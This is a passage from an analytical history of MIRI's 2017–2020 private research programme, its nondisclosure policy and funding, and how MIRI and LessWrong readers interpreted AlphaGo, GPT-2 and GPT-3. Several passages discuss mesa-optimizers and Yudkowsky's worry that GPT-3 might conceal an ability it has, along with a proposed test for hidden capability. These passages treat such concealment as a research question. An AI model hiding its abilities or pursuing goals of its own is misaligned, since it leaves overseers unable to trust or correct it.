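MIRI also planned experiments on specific alignment problems, which Soares said were deeper than any that researchers had tested in software. The obvious comparison was with DeepMind's grid worlds of the previous year. Soares did not name the problems, but he gave one example of a question the programme might answer, whether there is a reliable way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. Such a limit would have helped with mild optimisation, a problem from the 2016 machine-learning agenda.

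The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. The direction was therefore older than MIRI's 2017 change of forecast and nearly all the published evidence on scaling. MIRI may have put most of its effort into this research because of the new forecast, but the idea cannot have come from it.

### Haskell and type theory

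MIRI's programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Every value in Haskell has a type, such as a number or a list of words, and before running a program the computer checks that all its parts fit together. Type theory is the mathematics behind such checks. Some languages have more expressive types, called dependent types, which let a programmer state that joining a list of m items to a list of n items always produces a list of m + n items. The computer then verifies this for all possible lists without testing any of them. MIRI (2019) said that experience with dependent types was useful for its work.

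Type checks show little about a neural network. They can confirm that a network receives a picture of a certain size and returns one of ten labels, but its behaviour depends on the values of its parameters, which are all numbers and so have the same type. Haskell was a natural choice for people who wanted to reason about every part of a system, but it was rarely used to train large models.

Soares promised recruits clear feedback, such as answers to "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?" In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, described his private research as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs. A successful type check or proof shows that an idea is consistent, but not that it works on messy data, which machine-learning researchers test by running a model. Soares acknowledged that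 outsiders would probably see no practical interest in the work, and that MIRI's algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. For the time being, he wrote, people would have to judge progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

### A bet against one method

MIRI did experimental work after 2017, building software to test its researchers' intuitions and hiring people to do this faster. But by Soares's account the programme was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", and its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method that trains them.

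Part of the bet was that networks trained in this way would remain too opaque to align. A network's loss can fall without anyone understanding the network better, so scaling laws are not evidence against this. Research on what happens inside networks, such as Christopher Olah's work on image recognition, was much more relevant. That research required people who trained and examined networks, so MIRI depended on others to find out whether this part of its bet was right.

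MIRI was also betting that it could find an alternative in time and that developers would use it. Since the alternative might well be slower and harder to use, a developer who chose it would risk falling behind. MIRI's plan relied on a careful project with a large enough lead to spend extra time on safety, and in 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all its requirements. From January 2020, laboratories could use Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to predict how much a larger model would reduce loss. The more reliably rivals can improve by training larger models, the larger the lead a careful project needs to use another method without falling behind.

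Soares acknowledged in a footnote that descendants of deep learning might also be the easiest route to AI that people can align. Not everyone at MIRI worked on an alternative to deep learning. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, studied how to train networks safely. His largest project of 2020 was an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI with methods like those already in use. MIRI let its researchers follow their own views of the problem, and it was mainly its leaders who bet against gradient descent.

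### The decision to keep results private

In November 2018, MIRI announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI had been withholding many results since early 2017, so the policy partly made an existing practice official.

One reason for the secrecy was the danger of helping others build more capable AI. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what further ideas a basic insight might lead to, and that MIRI might need to delay publication for a long time to find out. He added that this danger was smaller if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. By this reasoning, researchers strongly impressed by scaling had less reason to keep their work secret.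 Soares kept the policy because MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

He also argued that privacy helped people think. Some researchers had been avoiding ideas whose possible misuse they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and put off considering its dangers until they wanted to publish it. This argument is plausible, though the evidence for it was the researchers' own impressions.

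The remaining reasons were about time. Soares thought that few outsiders would benefit from half-formed ideas, and that explaining them took time away from research. He had often met people who had read MIRI's papers but deeply misunderstood why MIRI did the work. MIRI's view had changed quickly, since in April 2017 it had said that writing a paper would often be worth the researchers' time.

### The cost in outside feedback

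Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, could do less to speed up other people's work, would get less useful criticism from outside, would have more trouble raising money, and would have to spend effort on keeping secrets. MIRI would try to make up for the difficulty in recruiting, and he was not very worried about the effect on other people's progress. He expected MIRI to bear the other three drawbacks in full. MIRI's leaders therefore knowingly accepted the loss of feedback.

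Feedback from machine-learning researchers had been useful to MIRI and its funders. The reviewers of 2016 could read three papers and explain why they doubted them, and an outstanding researcher could read *Logical Induction* in 2017 and admire it. Even with this feedback, Open Philanthropy had found it hard to evaluate the technical quality of MIRI's work. The new programme needed such reviewers more than the old one, because it was meant to replace a tool that machine-learning researchers used every day. They were most likely to know whether someone had already tried an idea, or whether it would fail on a realistic problem.

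MIRI had some machine-learning experience on its own staff. Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who joined in 2019, had worked at OpenAI on a program that played the video game Dota 2, and Seraphina Nix, who was due to start in February 2020, had done research with neural networks. But MIRI credited Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, with giving its engineering projects "practical grounding". Soares also wanted to keep the option of sharing results with selected groups. Machine-learning researchers may therefore have advised MIRI in private, but nobody else could read any objections they raised or check how MIRI answered them.

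The policy also ended MIRI's yearly predictions and scores out of 5 for each research area, which had been one of the few public measures of its progress. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gave that year's scores for public work.

| Area | Predicted for 2018 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| World-models | 3 | 1 |
| Delegating safely to other agents | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping a system's parts from pursuing other goals | 2 | 2 |
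| Other | 2 | 2 |

Scott Garrabrant made the predictions without expecting MIRI to keep so much of its research private, so the low scores don't show that the institute as a whole was doing badly. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose. Even results it intended to publish came out slowly. In November 2018 Soares said he had solved the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about how an agent can trust successors like itself. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but six months later MIRI still described it as forthcoming.

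### Objections to the policy

The news site Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI was the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. It called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because other researchers would learn from its consequences. OpenAI had itself said that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. But outsiders could learn only a limited amount from MIRI's example, since they could not see what the institute was discovering or how quickly.

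Readers on LessWrong raised more specific objections after *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a research field, but sensible for an institute that cared only about its own progress. Soares had already addressed outreach in the announcement. He thought most work motivated by AI risk was already aimed partly at persuading or recruiting people, so MIRI would do more good by working directly on the problem. He also believed that small groups often produce new concepts, which spread quickly once they are clear. His example was Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, from which newcomers could learn in a few days what had confused serious thinkers in the 1990s. The example supports publishing ideas once they are finished, and MIRI still had to finish its own.

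Donald Hobson worried about students, because he expected many future breakthroughs to come from people who were not yet researchers and who would normally prepare by reading MIRI's latest work. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe. MIRI relied on personal contact instead, running eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018 and eight more in 2019. The workshops helped MIRI recruit but could reach far fewer people than published notes.

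A commenter called TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on several of MIRI's old problems, including mild optimisation, and feared spending years on something MIRI had already solved. Soares had acknowledged this danger, writing that a long delay in releasing a result makes it more likely that others will rediscover it and waste their time. He invited such researchers to get in touch or join MIRI, but this was of little use to someone who wanted to stay at a university and build on published results.

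Charlie Steiner doubted the research itself. He expected any model that can classify pictures of cats to be quite complicated, and was sceptical that a different kind of model would prevent that. He wondered whether a design could instead divide the complexity into pieces small enough for a person to follow. This is a serious objection to the hope for transparent systems. MIRI could have answered it with a small working example, but under its policy it would have needed a specific reason to publish one.

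Other readers defended the policy. David Manheim said that researchers trying to prevent biological attacks face the same difficulty, because discussing how to stop an attack can give attackers ideas. He agreed that keeping private thoughts separate from public ones has a real drawback. His comparison supports secrecy about particular dangerous findings more clearly than secrecy about most of an institute's work.

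### Money and staff

MIRI kept growing despite its secrecy. Its spending increased about three-and-a-half-fold in three years, and after 2017 it spent more each year than it had planned.

| Year | Planned spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million | just below $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $4.4–5.5 million | about $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | slightly above $7.4 million |

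Some of this growth went to expenses other than research. In 2018 MIRI spent about $300,000 on a new office and a large share of its extra money on recruiting, including about $170,000 more than planned on internships. In 2020 much of the unplanned cost came from moving staff out of Berkeley and taking other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A boom in cryptocurrency prices made donors unusually generous in 2017 and helped MIRI raise $5.8 million. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, with most of the year's donations arriving before the new policy was public. MIRI (2018) said the extra money had allowed it to pay experienced programmers competitive salaries. In 2020 it listed about $6.4 million in support, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI could therefore raise money without showing most of its work, but it relied heavily on one large funder.

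In December 2017 MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. Two years later it had nearly met that target. It had eight more researchers and expected a ninth, who would bring the team to 20. It planned to hire about ten more people by the end of 2021.

### "Largely failed"

MIRI's public reports on the programme became less confident each year. In its review of 2018, it called progress steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because writing software had taken a long time. In December 2019, Soares said progress had been slower than expected. He felt less confused every week, citing the discovery that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. But he was disappointed to have spent so much time clarifying his own ideas. He still thought the work was on a productive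 track and expected more exciting results "before too long".

In December 2020 MIRI published a statement in which Soares wrote that the attempt to find a practical foundation for AI without gradient descent had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Some of the staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. Many, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. Agent foundations was not part of the failure, and MIRI published new mathematical work in that area the same year.

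Soares did not know why the project had failed. He said MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be very hard, or the theory behind the project might be wrong. The work was stopped partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought human-level AI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. He preferred to look for something with a real chance of being ready in time. He was weighing the research against a deadline, as his earlier arguments required, but he did not say how far off he thought the deadline was, or whether the language models of 2019 and 2020 had affected his estimate.

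MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their own approach, but they remained pessimistic about most published proposals and expected that MIRI's next projects would probably not resemble the research popular elsewhere. These views were consistent, because a failure to replace gradient descent is no evidence that people can align the systems it produces. But those systems now seemed more likely to arrive before any alternative, which gave at least some of MIRI's senior researchers a reason to study them directly.

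Whether MIRI's distance from machine learning did any harm depends partly on which of Soares's three causes was the real one. If the team carried out the work badly, colleagues with more experience of building learning systems might have helped. If the theory was wrong, outside reviewers might have noticed before MIRI had spent several years on it. If the problem was too hard for anyone, neither colleagues nor reviewers would have made much difference. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the policy kept any dangerous ideas from AI developers, because MIRI kept the designs, the code and the results of the experiments private.

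Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how MIRI responded to scaling. Its researchers may have studied the new language models closely and discussed them at length in private, so the lack of a public analysis from 2017 on is weaker evidence of neglect than it would be for an institute that normally published its work.

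## How MIRI and its readers took AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3

MIRI kept most of its results private from 2017, but Yudkowsky and the readers of LessWrong continued to discuss other people's systems in public. Critics who think MIRI dismissed neural networks often cite an earlier blog post, which Yudkowsky wrote when the institute was still called the Singularity Institute. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, dated the post to November 17, 2008, and repeated a summary of its main point, that logical and connectionist AI are only two designs out of many.

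### What Yudkowsky denied in 2008

Logical AI systems reasoned from hand-written rules, such as "all humans are mortal". Enthusiasts for connectionist systems, or neural networks, argued that decades of failure with hand-written logic showed the need for the opposite approach. Yudkowsky denied that this followed. He wrote that nobody can infer what will work from ten thousand failed programs. He likewise said that the failure of neural networks to produce general intelligence in 30 years did not by itself support any particular conclusion.

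He wrote that backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each of a network's parameters would affect the error, succeeds on a wide class of practical problems and involves deeper mathematics than hand-written rules. He thought traditional logical AI would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the Moon, but he made no claim that strong about networks.

His tone was less neutral. He complained that people who wanted an original idea for AI kept proposing neural networks because of a marketing campaign three decades old. Some LessWrong readers have since argued that he was only attacking a bad argument, that a machine which resembles the brain in one respect will also be intelligent. Others think that nobody who expected networks to succeed would have written this way. The text fits both readings, since a person can reject a bad argument for a conclusion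 and also doubt the conclusion. He made no forecast about networks there that later results could refute.

Yudkowsky also did not ask what a much larger network might do, though he mentioned that networks usually had three layers. He had just come across a good example of what large amounts of data could achieve. At a conference the day before, someone had told him that Google's Arabic translator was a triumph for connectionism, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic and they had built it from a massive collection of text. Yudkowsky replied that Google seemed to be using well-understood statistical algorithms. He checked with Peter Norvig of Google, who said the team had started from a proper probabilistic calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it. By Yudkowsky's account, they discussed the kind of algorithm but not how much the amount of text had contributed. Few people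 would have asked about that in 2008. Gwern later recalled that even one of the most enthusiastic network researchers of the time had little more to show than winning a contest to recognise handwritten digits.

### AlphaGo in 2016

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, had beaten the European Go champion by five games to none. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook on January 27 that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained before human-level AI, and that this was one, unlike chess computers and self-driving cars. The result had come at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go. He had already told people privately that he would treat a neural-network program far ahead of the trend at Go as a warning.

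He thought AlphaGo showed that human intelligence might not be very complicated and that current algorithms contained some of its foundations, though he did not conclude that deep learning itself would lead to human-level AI. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in a machine's ability to write programs.

LessWrong readers disagreed about how much this should change forecasts. One sceptic said he would move his only "very little in a sooner direction", and another reader asked him to replace such vague terms with numbers. A third pointed out that experts already gave human-level AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2050, so Yudkowsky was not contradicting them.

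In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match, Yudkowsky (2016) mainly used the program to illustrate ideas about ideal agents. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning by any margin, so it gave up the visible lead in territory that professionals expected from a strong opponent. Yudkowsky suggested imagining such a player as a time machine that outputs whichever move will lead to a win. People could not predict its next move without being as good at Go themselves, but they could predict that it would win. MIRI studied this same difficulty under the name Vingean reflection. The comparison explains well why the professionals misread the games, and it requires no information about how DeepMind had trained the program or how large its networks were.

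Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some strange moves. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this had surprised him and partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought AlphaGo was probably superhuman with bugs. He said MIRI had not tried to think through that case in much detail. It depended heavily on how engineers built the system, and it would arise only if advanced AI did little or nothing to improve itself, a possibility to which MIRI was "only just starting to turn our attention". This is some of the best evidence from the time that MIRI's choice of problems limited what it could say about trained networks. Machine learning had just produced a very capable system with unexplained weaknesses, and MIRI's researchers had no general theory of it. Seven weeks later MIRI announced its project on machine learning.

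Yudkowsky attributed the speed of AlphaGo's progress mainly to a "big insight" at DeepMind, which the company then backed with research effort and computing power. He expected more powerful AI to advance in big jumps for the same reason, with more hardware making each jump bigger. Scaling laws later described smooth improvement instead, though both accounts can be partly right, because particular abilities may appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. But someone watching for the next insight would pay little attention to an experiment that only made an old design larger.

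Yudkowsky did mention computing power that September, when he wrote that it was amazing that neural networks worked at all, and terrifying that people could put in enough processing power to make the training methods work.

### The forecasts of April 2017

MIRI's strategy post of April 2017 explained AlphaGo differently. Soares, whose ideas it presented, did not consider AlphaGo a large conceptual advance. He thought the important discovery was that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a task as difficult as professional Go. Fairly general algorithms and plenty of computing power had been enough. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other fields.

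This resembled the idea behind the scaling hypothesis, eight months before the Baidu team published its measurements. MIRI noticed the evidence and drew a sensible conclusion from it. But by "scaled" Soares meant that researchers had applied known methods to a harder task. He did not claim that performance follows a predictable curve as a model grows, and one program's success could not have shown that.

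AlphaGo was only one of four examples of evidence that MIRI listed. The others were that AI research was attracting more money and talent, that leading laboratories openly aimed at human-level general AI, and that groups with this aim looked more profitable. As a result, the research staff on average thought it moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier that human-level general AI would arrive before 2035. They still gave a medium-to-high probability to its not arriving by then.

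MIRI responded in two main ways. It began the exploratory research that became its private programme, partly because it now expected advanced AI to share more features with existing machine learning. It also worked more on its relationships with the leading laboratories, because it thought that if little time remained, few important new organisations would appear and the existing ones would have more influence. It was working on a research project with DeepMind, was on good terms with OpenAI, and planned to exchange views with both about the assumptions behind their research.

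MIRI's public plans for the year were mostly about logical uncertainty, decision theory and the other topics of its 2014 agenda, and did not include a study of scaling. MIRI could not have afforded experiments like Baidu's, but it could have produced an analysis like OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which relied mainly on published information and arithmetic. It had staff who could do this, and AlphaGo had just changed their forecasts. They appear to have used the evidence to decide how urgently to work, but not to have studied the trend itself.

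### AlphaGo Zero and the debate with Robin Hanson

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which it called the strongest version of AlphaGo so far. The program learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became superhuman within three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) discussed it as evidence in his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI project might suddenly pull far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky called such a jump "foom".

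As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to advance gradually, through large amounts of specialised knowledge and through components that many companies would build and trade. AlphaGo Zero looked bad for this view. It discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better than its predecessors. It was also simpler, with one network instead of two, and DeepMind had not needed to buy parts from other makers of Go programs. Yudkowsky had expected sudden gains mainly from AI systems that improve themselves, but this gain was very fast and involved no self-improvement. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

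Hanson replied that one capable system's reliance on a single simple tool was little evidence either way, and suggested studying how complex the strongest and broadest systems generally were. This was the better research proposal, because a survey of many systems could have tested whether simple designs were also doing best outside Go. Go has fixed rules and lets a program generate unlimited practice games, so success there might not carry over to messier fields, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged. The scaling studies of the next three years partly answered that question for language.

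MIRI (2017) reported the exchange in its November newsletter and said that AlphaGo Zero had become superhuman within three days "using 4 TPUs", which are Google's chips for neural networks. Yudkowsky gave the same figure. It is misleading as a measure of the computation used in training, because it counts only the chips the finished program needed to play. OpenAI later estimated that training AlphaGo Zero had taken 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the largest training run in its 2018 analysis. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. Yudkowsky did mention that other groups might be unable to copy the program because they lacked Google's chips, but he attributed the two years of rapid progress to a better and simpler design. Anyone who relied on the newsletter would not have learned how much computation the training took.

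That autumn Yudkowsky also published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that no single event was likely to convince people that advanced AI was near. MIRI quoted a passage from it in another newsletter. Yudkowsky wrote that even after AlphaGo and so many machine-learning papers, it was hard to guess how many more insights researchers needed, and that it would be just as hard after the next breakthrough. He said people could act despite that uncertainty or wait until it was too late to help much.

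This view explains MIRI's lack of interest in measuring trends better than any belief that networks would fail. If no evidence can settle how much time is left, and the right response is to start work at once, then plotting performance against computing power is not very useful. The argument is a good reply to people who wanted to wait but a weaker guide to what to work on, because a world with ten years left calls for different research than one with fifty. MIRI itself had changed its priorities in April after changing its forecasts. Yudkowsky was also counting the remaining distance in insights, which nobody can measure beforehand, rather than in computation, which OpenAI measured in 2018.

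### A reader's predictions after GPT-2

On March 21, 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a LessWrong reader wrote down guesses about its successor and scored them when GPT-3 appeared.

| Question | Guess in March 2019 | Outcome | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | May 2020 | True |
| Who will build it, and will they advertise it? | OpenAI, but the public will not know until 2021 | OpenAI published it in 2020 | False |
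| What data will it use? | 400 GB of text, plus pictures | 570 GB of text | True for text, false for pictures |
| What will it do? | Translate, and turn text into pictures and pictures into text, at 70% of human performance | Text only | False for pictures |
| How many parameters? | 100 billion to 1 trillion | 175 billion | True |
| How much computation? | No idea | Several thousand petaflop/s-days | Not scored |

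The guess about parameters is the most impressive. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, so the reader was predicting that OpenAI would build a model roughly 70 to 700 times larger within about two years. GPT-3 was 117 times larger. Another reader thought the mistake about pictures came from assuming that OpenAI would put all its work into one model, when it was developing image models separately.

One person's guesses are weak evidence about a whole community, and the reader gave a wide range for the parameter count. Predicting that a company will build a bigger model is also easier than predicting what it can do. Still, the reader made these predictions ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their formulas, which suggests that an outsider could take the trend seriously without seeing a laboratory's experiments.

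Other readers changed their minds when the formulas appeared. One had argued in an essay on GPT-2 that the transformer might be specially suited to language, but withdrew this about a year later, citing two OpenAI papers on scaling from 2020. The first made it seem more plausible that an older kind of network would behave like GPT-2 if it had far more data and computation. The second showed that what researchers had learned about transformers from text also applied to images, video and mathematics. The writer now considered transformers a good default design for the computing power available, and perhaps not specially suited to language.

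### The reception of GPT-3

GPT-3 at first made less of an impression than GPT-2. OpenAI released the paper without a blog post, and according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, researchers showed remarkably little interest. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training a model more than a hundred times larger for moderate gains in test scores. He summed up the consensus with the title of a LessWrong essay, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The essay appeared the day after OpenAI's paper, so the site's readers were among those who played the result down.

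They also discussed it seriously. In a draft for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, the author found the arithmetic results most striking. The six smallest GPT-3 models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, got fewer than 20% of two-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion parameters got more than half right. The largest, with 175 billion, got all of them right, and more than 80% of three-digit additions.

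Some readers wondered whether the model was only reproducing sums from its training data. OpenAI's researchers had searched that data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. They reported that the model often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. One reader replied that a model which had memorised only single-digit sums, and applied them column by column, would make the same mistake. But such a model would fail every two-digit sum that requires carrying, and the largest model got these right, so it must usually have carried correctly.

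The newsletter's author called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration that ordinary gradient descent could produce general reasoning if the training tasks were varied enough. The author also connected it to the danger of mesa-optimizers, which Hubinger and colleagues had described a year earlier, so MIRI's theoretical work was helping at least one reader interpret a scaling result. GPT-3 offered some evidence that networks learn to reason, but none that they search for plans to reach goals of their own.

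Another reader applied an old argument of Yudkowsky's, that the range between weak and strong human performance is narrow and AI will cross it quickly. On analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2% when given some examples, compared with 57% for the average applicant. That was over 10 percentage points higher than the 13-billion-parameter model's score. The reader guessed that human scores typically vary by about that much, so one large increase in size might have moved the model past many applicants. The reader still thought that GPT-3 looked more like a flexible service than a step towards general intelligence, since it did what people asked and did not come up with its own tasks.

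The LessWrong writer orthonormal, who built machine-learning models, changed his forecast more. In *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, he said he had worried for several years that AI might be only "one or two cognitive breakthroughs" away from having an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution. After GPT-3 he thought the number might be zero. *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?* quoted his view that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it" and asked readers when this could happen. One reader gave a 90% chance before 2025 if orthonormal was right and somebody built, within months, a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3. Nobody built one that quickly. Some readers were therefore expecting too much from scale by the summer of 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole community ignored it.

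### Yudkowsky's $1,000 offer

Yudkowsky's main public comment on GPT-3 was a series of Twitter posts in July 2020. Someone playing *AI Dungeon*, a text game that used GPT-3, had tried and failed to teach a character called John to recognise balanced parentheses, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. Yudkowsky pointed out that GPT-3's task was to predict how the text would continue, and that a reader of the conversation might well expect John to fail. He found it alarming that nobody knew whether GPT-3 was unable to recognise balanced parentheses, or was able to and had written a character who couldn't.

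He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could settle the question, but did not expect to have to pay. He also urged OpenAI to store enough information to repeat any run exactly and, more importantly, to find out what happens inside such systems.

Many readers were unconvinced. One spent hours trying to get a mathematician, a calculator and a simulated programming language in the game to check brackets. None could do so reliably, although there was no reason for a computer program in the story to seem stupid. This reader decided that GPT-3 was closer to an elaborate autocomplete, and that Yudkowsky was demanding unreasonably strong proof against his own speculation. Others thought the point was obvious, because a model trained to imitate internet text will imitate stupid remarks when the context calls for them.

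A more useful reply proposed an experiment that required only access to the model. Because GPT-3 assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, a researcher could ask the same question after introducing a clever character and after introducing a dull one, then compare the probabilities of the correct answer. If the correct answer were much more probable from the clever character, the model would have an ability it did not use when playing the dull one. Repeating this with harder questions would show where the ability ended. The test would not reveal what happens inside the network, which was what Yudkowsky most wanted to know, but it would have replaced part of the argument with a measurement.

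Yudkowsky took GPT-3 seriously enough to ask whether it was hiding an ability, so he was certainly not dismissing it. His question was about transparency, which had been the main reason for MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent. He did not discuss what a model a hundred times larger might do. He mentioned only in passing that GPT-3 could apparently write code, although in 2016 he had named a jump in programming ability as a possible next warning sign. (GPT-3's programs were still unreliable, so he may not have thought that it qualified.)

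### Gwern's explanation of why size helps

Gwern wrote his essay on scaling partly because GPT-3 was getting so little attention. To explain why a larger network should learn something better than a longer list of memorised facts, he starts from the idea that a big network contains a huge number of possible smaller models. Early in training, the smaller models that memorise examples or use superficial clues do best, because they are the quickest to learn.

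A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so training on limited data does little to favor the method. But GPT-3's training text contained too much arithmetic for such a list to cover. As the examples accumulate, the list has to keep growing while the method stays the same size, and eventually the simplest model that predicts the text well is one that can add. Gwern thought that networks come to learn new tasks from a few examples in the same way, once they have seen so many slightly different tasks that handling each one separately would take too much capacity.

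He presented this as a suggestion and acknowledged that researchers were still debating why large networks generalise so well. If he was right, the prospects for scaling depended on the variety of the data as well as the number of parameters. His account also makes sense of the sudden improvement in arithmetic, though it gives no way to predict when an ability will appear.

Gwern thought cost was a poor objection. Training GPT-3 had probably cost about $5 million, a lot for a machine-learning experiment but very little for a government or a large company. He expected models with trillions of parameters to be affordable. He was much harsher about researchers, writing that they had no coherent model of how AI progresses and learned nothing from their failed predictions. His evidence was mostly the tone of their public reactions.

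He also complained that standard tests missed much of what GPT-3 could do. He suggested developing something like the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, François Chollet's set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples.

Gwern wrongly predicted in 2020 that few organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3. About two years later he wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling. Safety researchers were moving in the same direction. A LessWrong writer sceptical of scaling later complained that he kept seeing arguments for it on the site and few against, and that too much safety work might be going into transformers.

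### Did machine-learning researchers judge scale better?

Gwern's account suggests that most people who trained models judged scaling no better than MIRI did, which counts against the idea that MIRI underrated it for lack of such people. In his view, the leaders of DeepMind in 2020 expected to reproduce the human brain's abilities one module at a time, and Google Brain was too interested in practical products to fund something as speculative as scaling. OpenAI, which had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind, behaved like a start-up that believed it knew an important secret. In 2023, Gwern wrote that nearly everyone had been wrong about when deep learning would succeed, including himself and Yudkowsky, who also admitted it that year. He made an exception for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, although Legg had based half of his forecast on advances in neuroscience that turned out to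 matter little.

Gwern strongly favors scaling and judged these laboratories from outside, but some people inside the field agree with him about the general mistake. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, admitted in 2023 that he too had misjudged what large networks would do.

A 2016 survey gives a more favourable picture of the profession. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* called their accuracy "mind-boggling", noting that they had expected AI to write high-school history essays by about 2023. In one group of predictions they were wrong only about the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then. Overall, though, language and programming advanced faster than they had expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Respondents to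 a second survey, in mid-2022, thought AI was still years away from writing such an essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. Experts who had seen GPT-3 were therefore less accurate on this question than those who had not, which makes it harder to attribute the earlier success to a good understanding of scaling.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the people who bet on scale early. Gwern named Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever as the leading believers in scaling at OpenAI. Both had trained models themselves, so they didn't have to rely on other people's results. Sutskever helped build the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and Amodei was the lead author of the 2016 speech-recognition experiments.

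Many early believers in scale had trained models, but few other people who trained models shared their belief. The reason may be that only a particular kind of experience helped, though this is a guess based on a handful of careers. Someone who trains one model of a fixed size learns how to make it work, but learns little about what would happen if it were a hundred times larger. To learn that, a researcher has to train the same design at many sizes or on many amounts of data and see how the results change. Before 2020 few people had the money or the curiosity to do this, and most machine-learning researchers had no more direct experience of it than MIRI's mathematicians.

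Even a rare belief can matter to a small organisation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before GPT-3 one in 20 safety researchers who had trained models took scaling seriously, compared with one in 100 of those who hadn't. A team of ten with that experience would then have about a 40% chance of including someone who did, compared with about 10% for a team of ten without it. Even the experienced team would probably have nobody arguing for scale.

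In 2020, one LessWrong reader replied to Gwern that much safety research seemed likely to help with a hypothetical kind of AI and not with the systems people were building. Another listed reasons why a researcher might reasonably continue such work. The researcher might think large networks were hopeless to align and prepare for the possibility that AI would take longer, might lose too much time learning a new field, or might see no useful project to join. These reasons are respectable, but each depends on how soon trained networks would become powerful, which the scaling results helped to estimate.

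A third reader imagined a small safety organisation, founded around 2010, that had worked only on the best AI systems of its day. Early practical results might have brought it talent and money, which it could have moved to deep learning once that began to succeed. Or it might have committed itself to methods that were obsolete by 2015 and been ridiculed. The second possibility is a fair defence of MIRI's decision not to work on the AI methods popular in 2010 or 2013. The defence is weaker after April 2017, by which time MIRI itself had written that existing techniques were meeting surprisingly few obstacles.

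## MIRI's later statements about its strategy, 2021 to 2026

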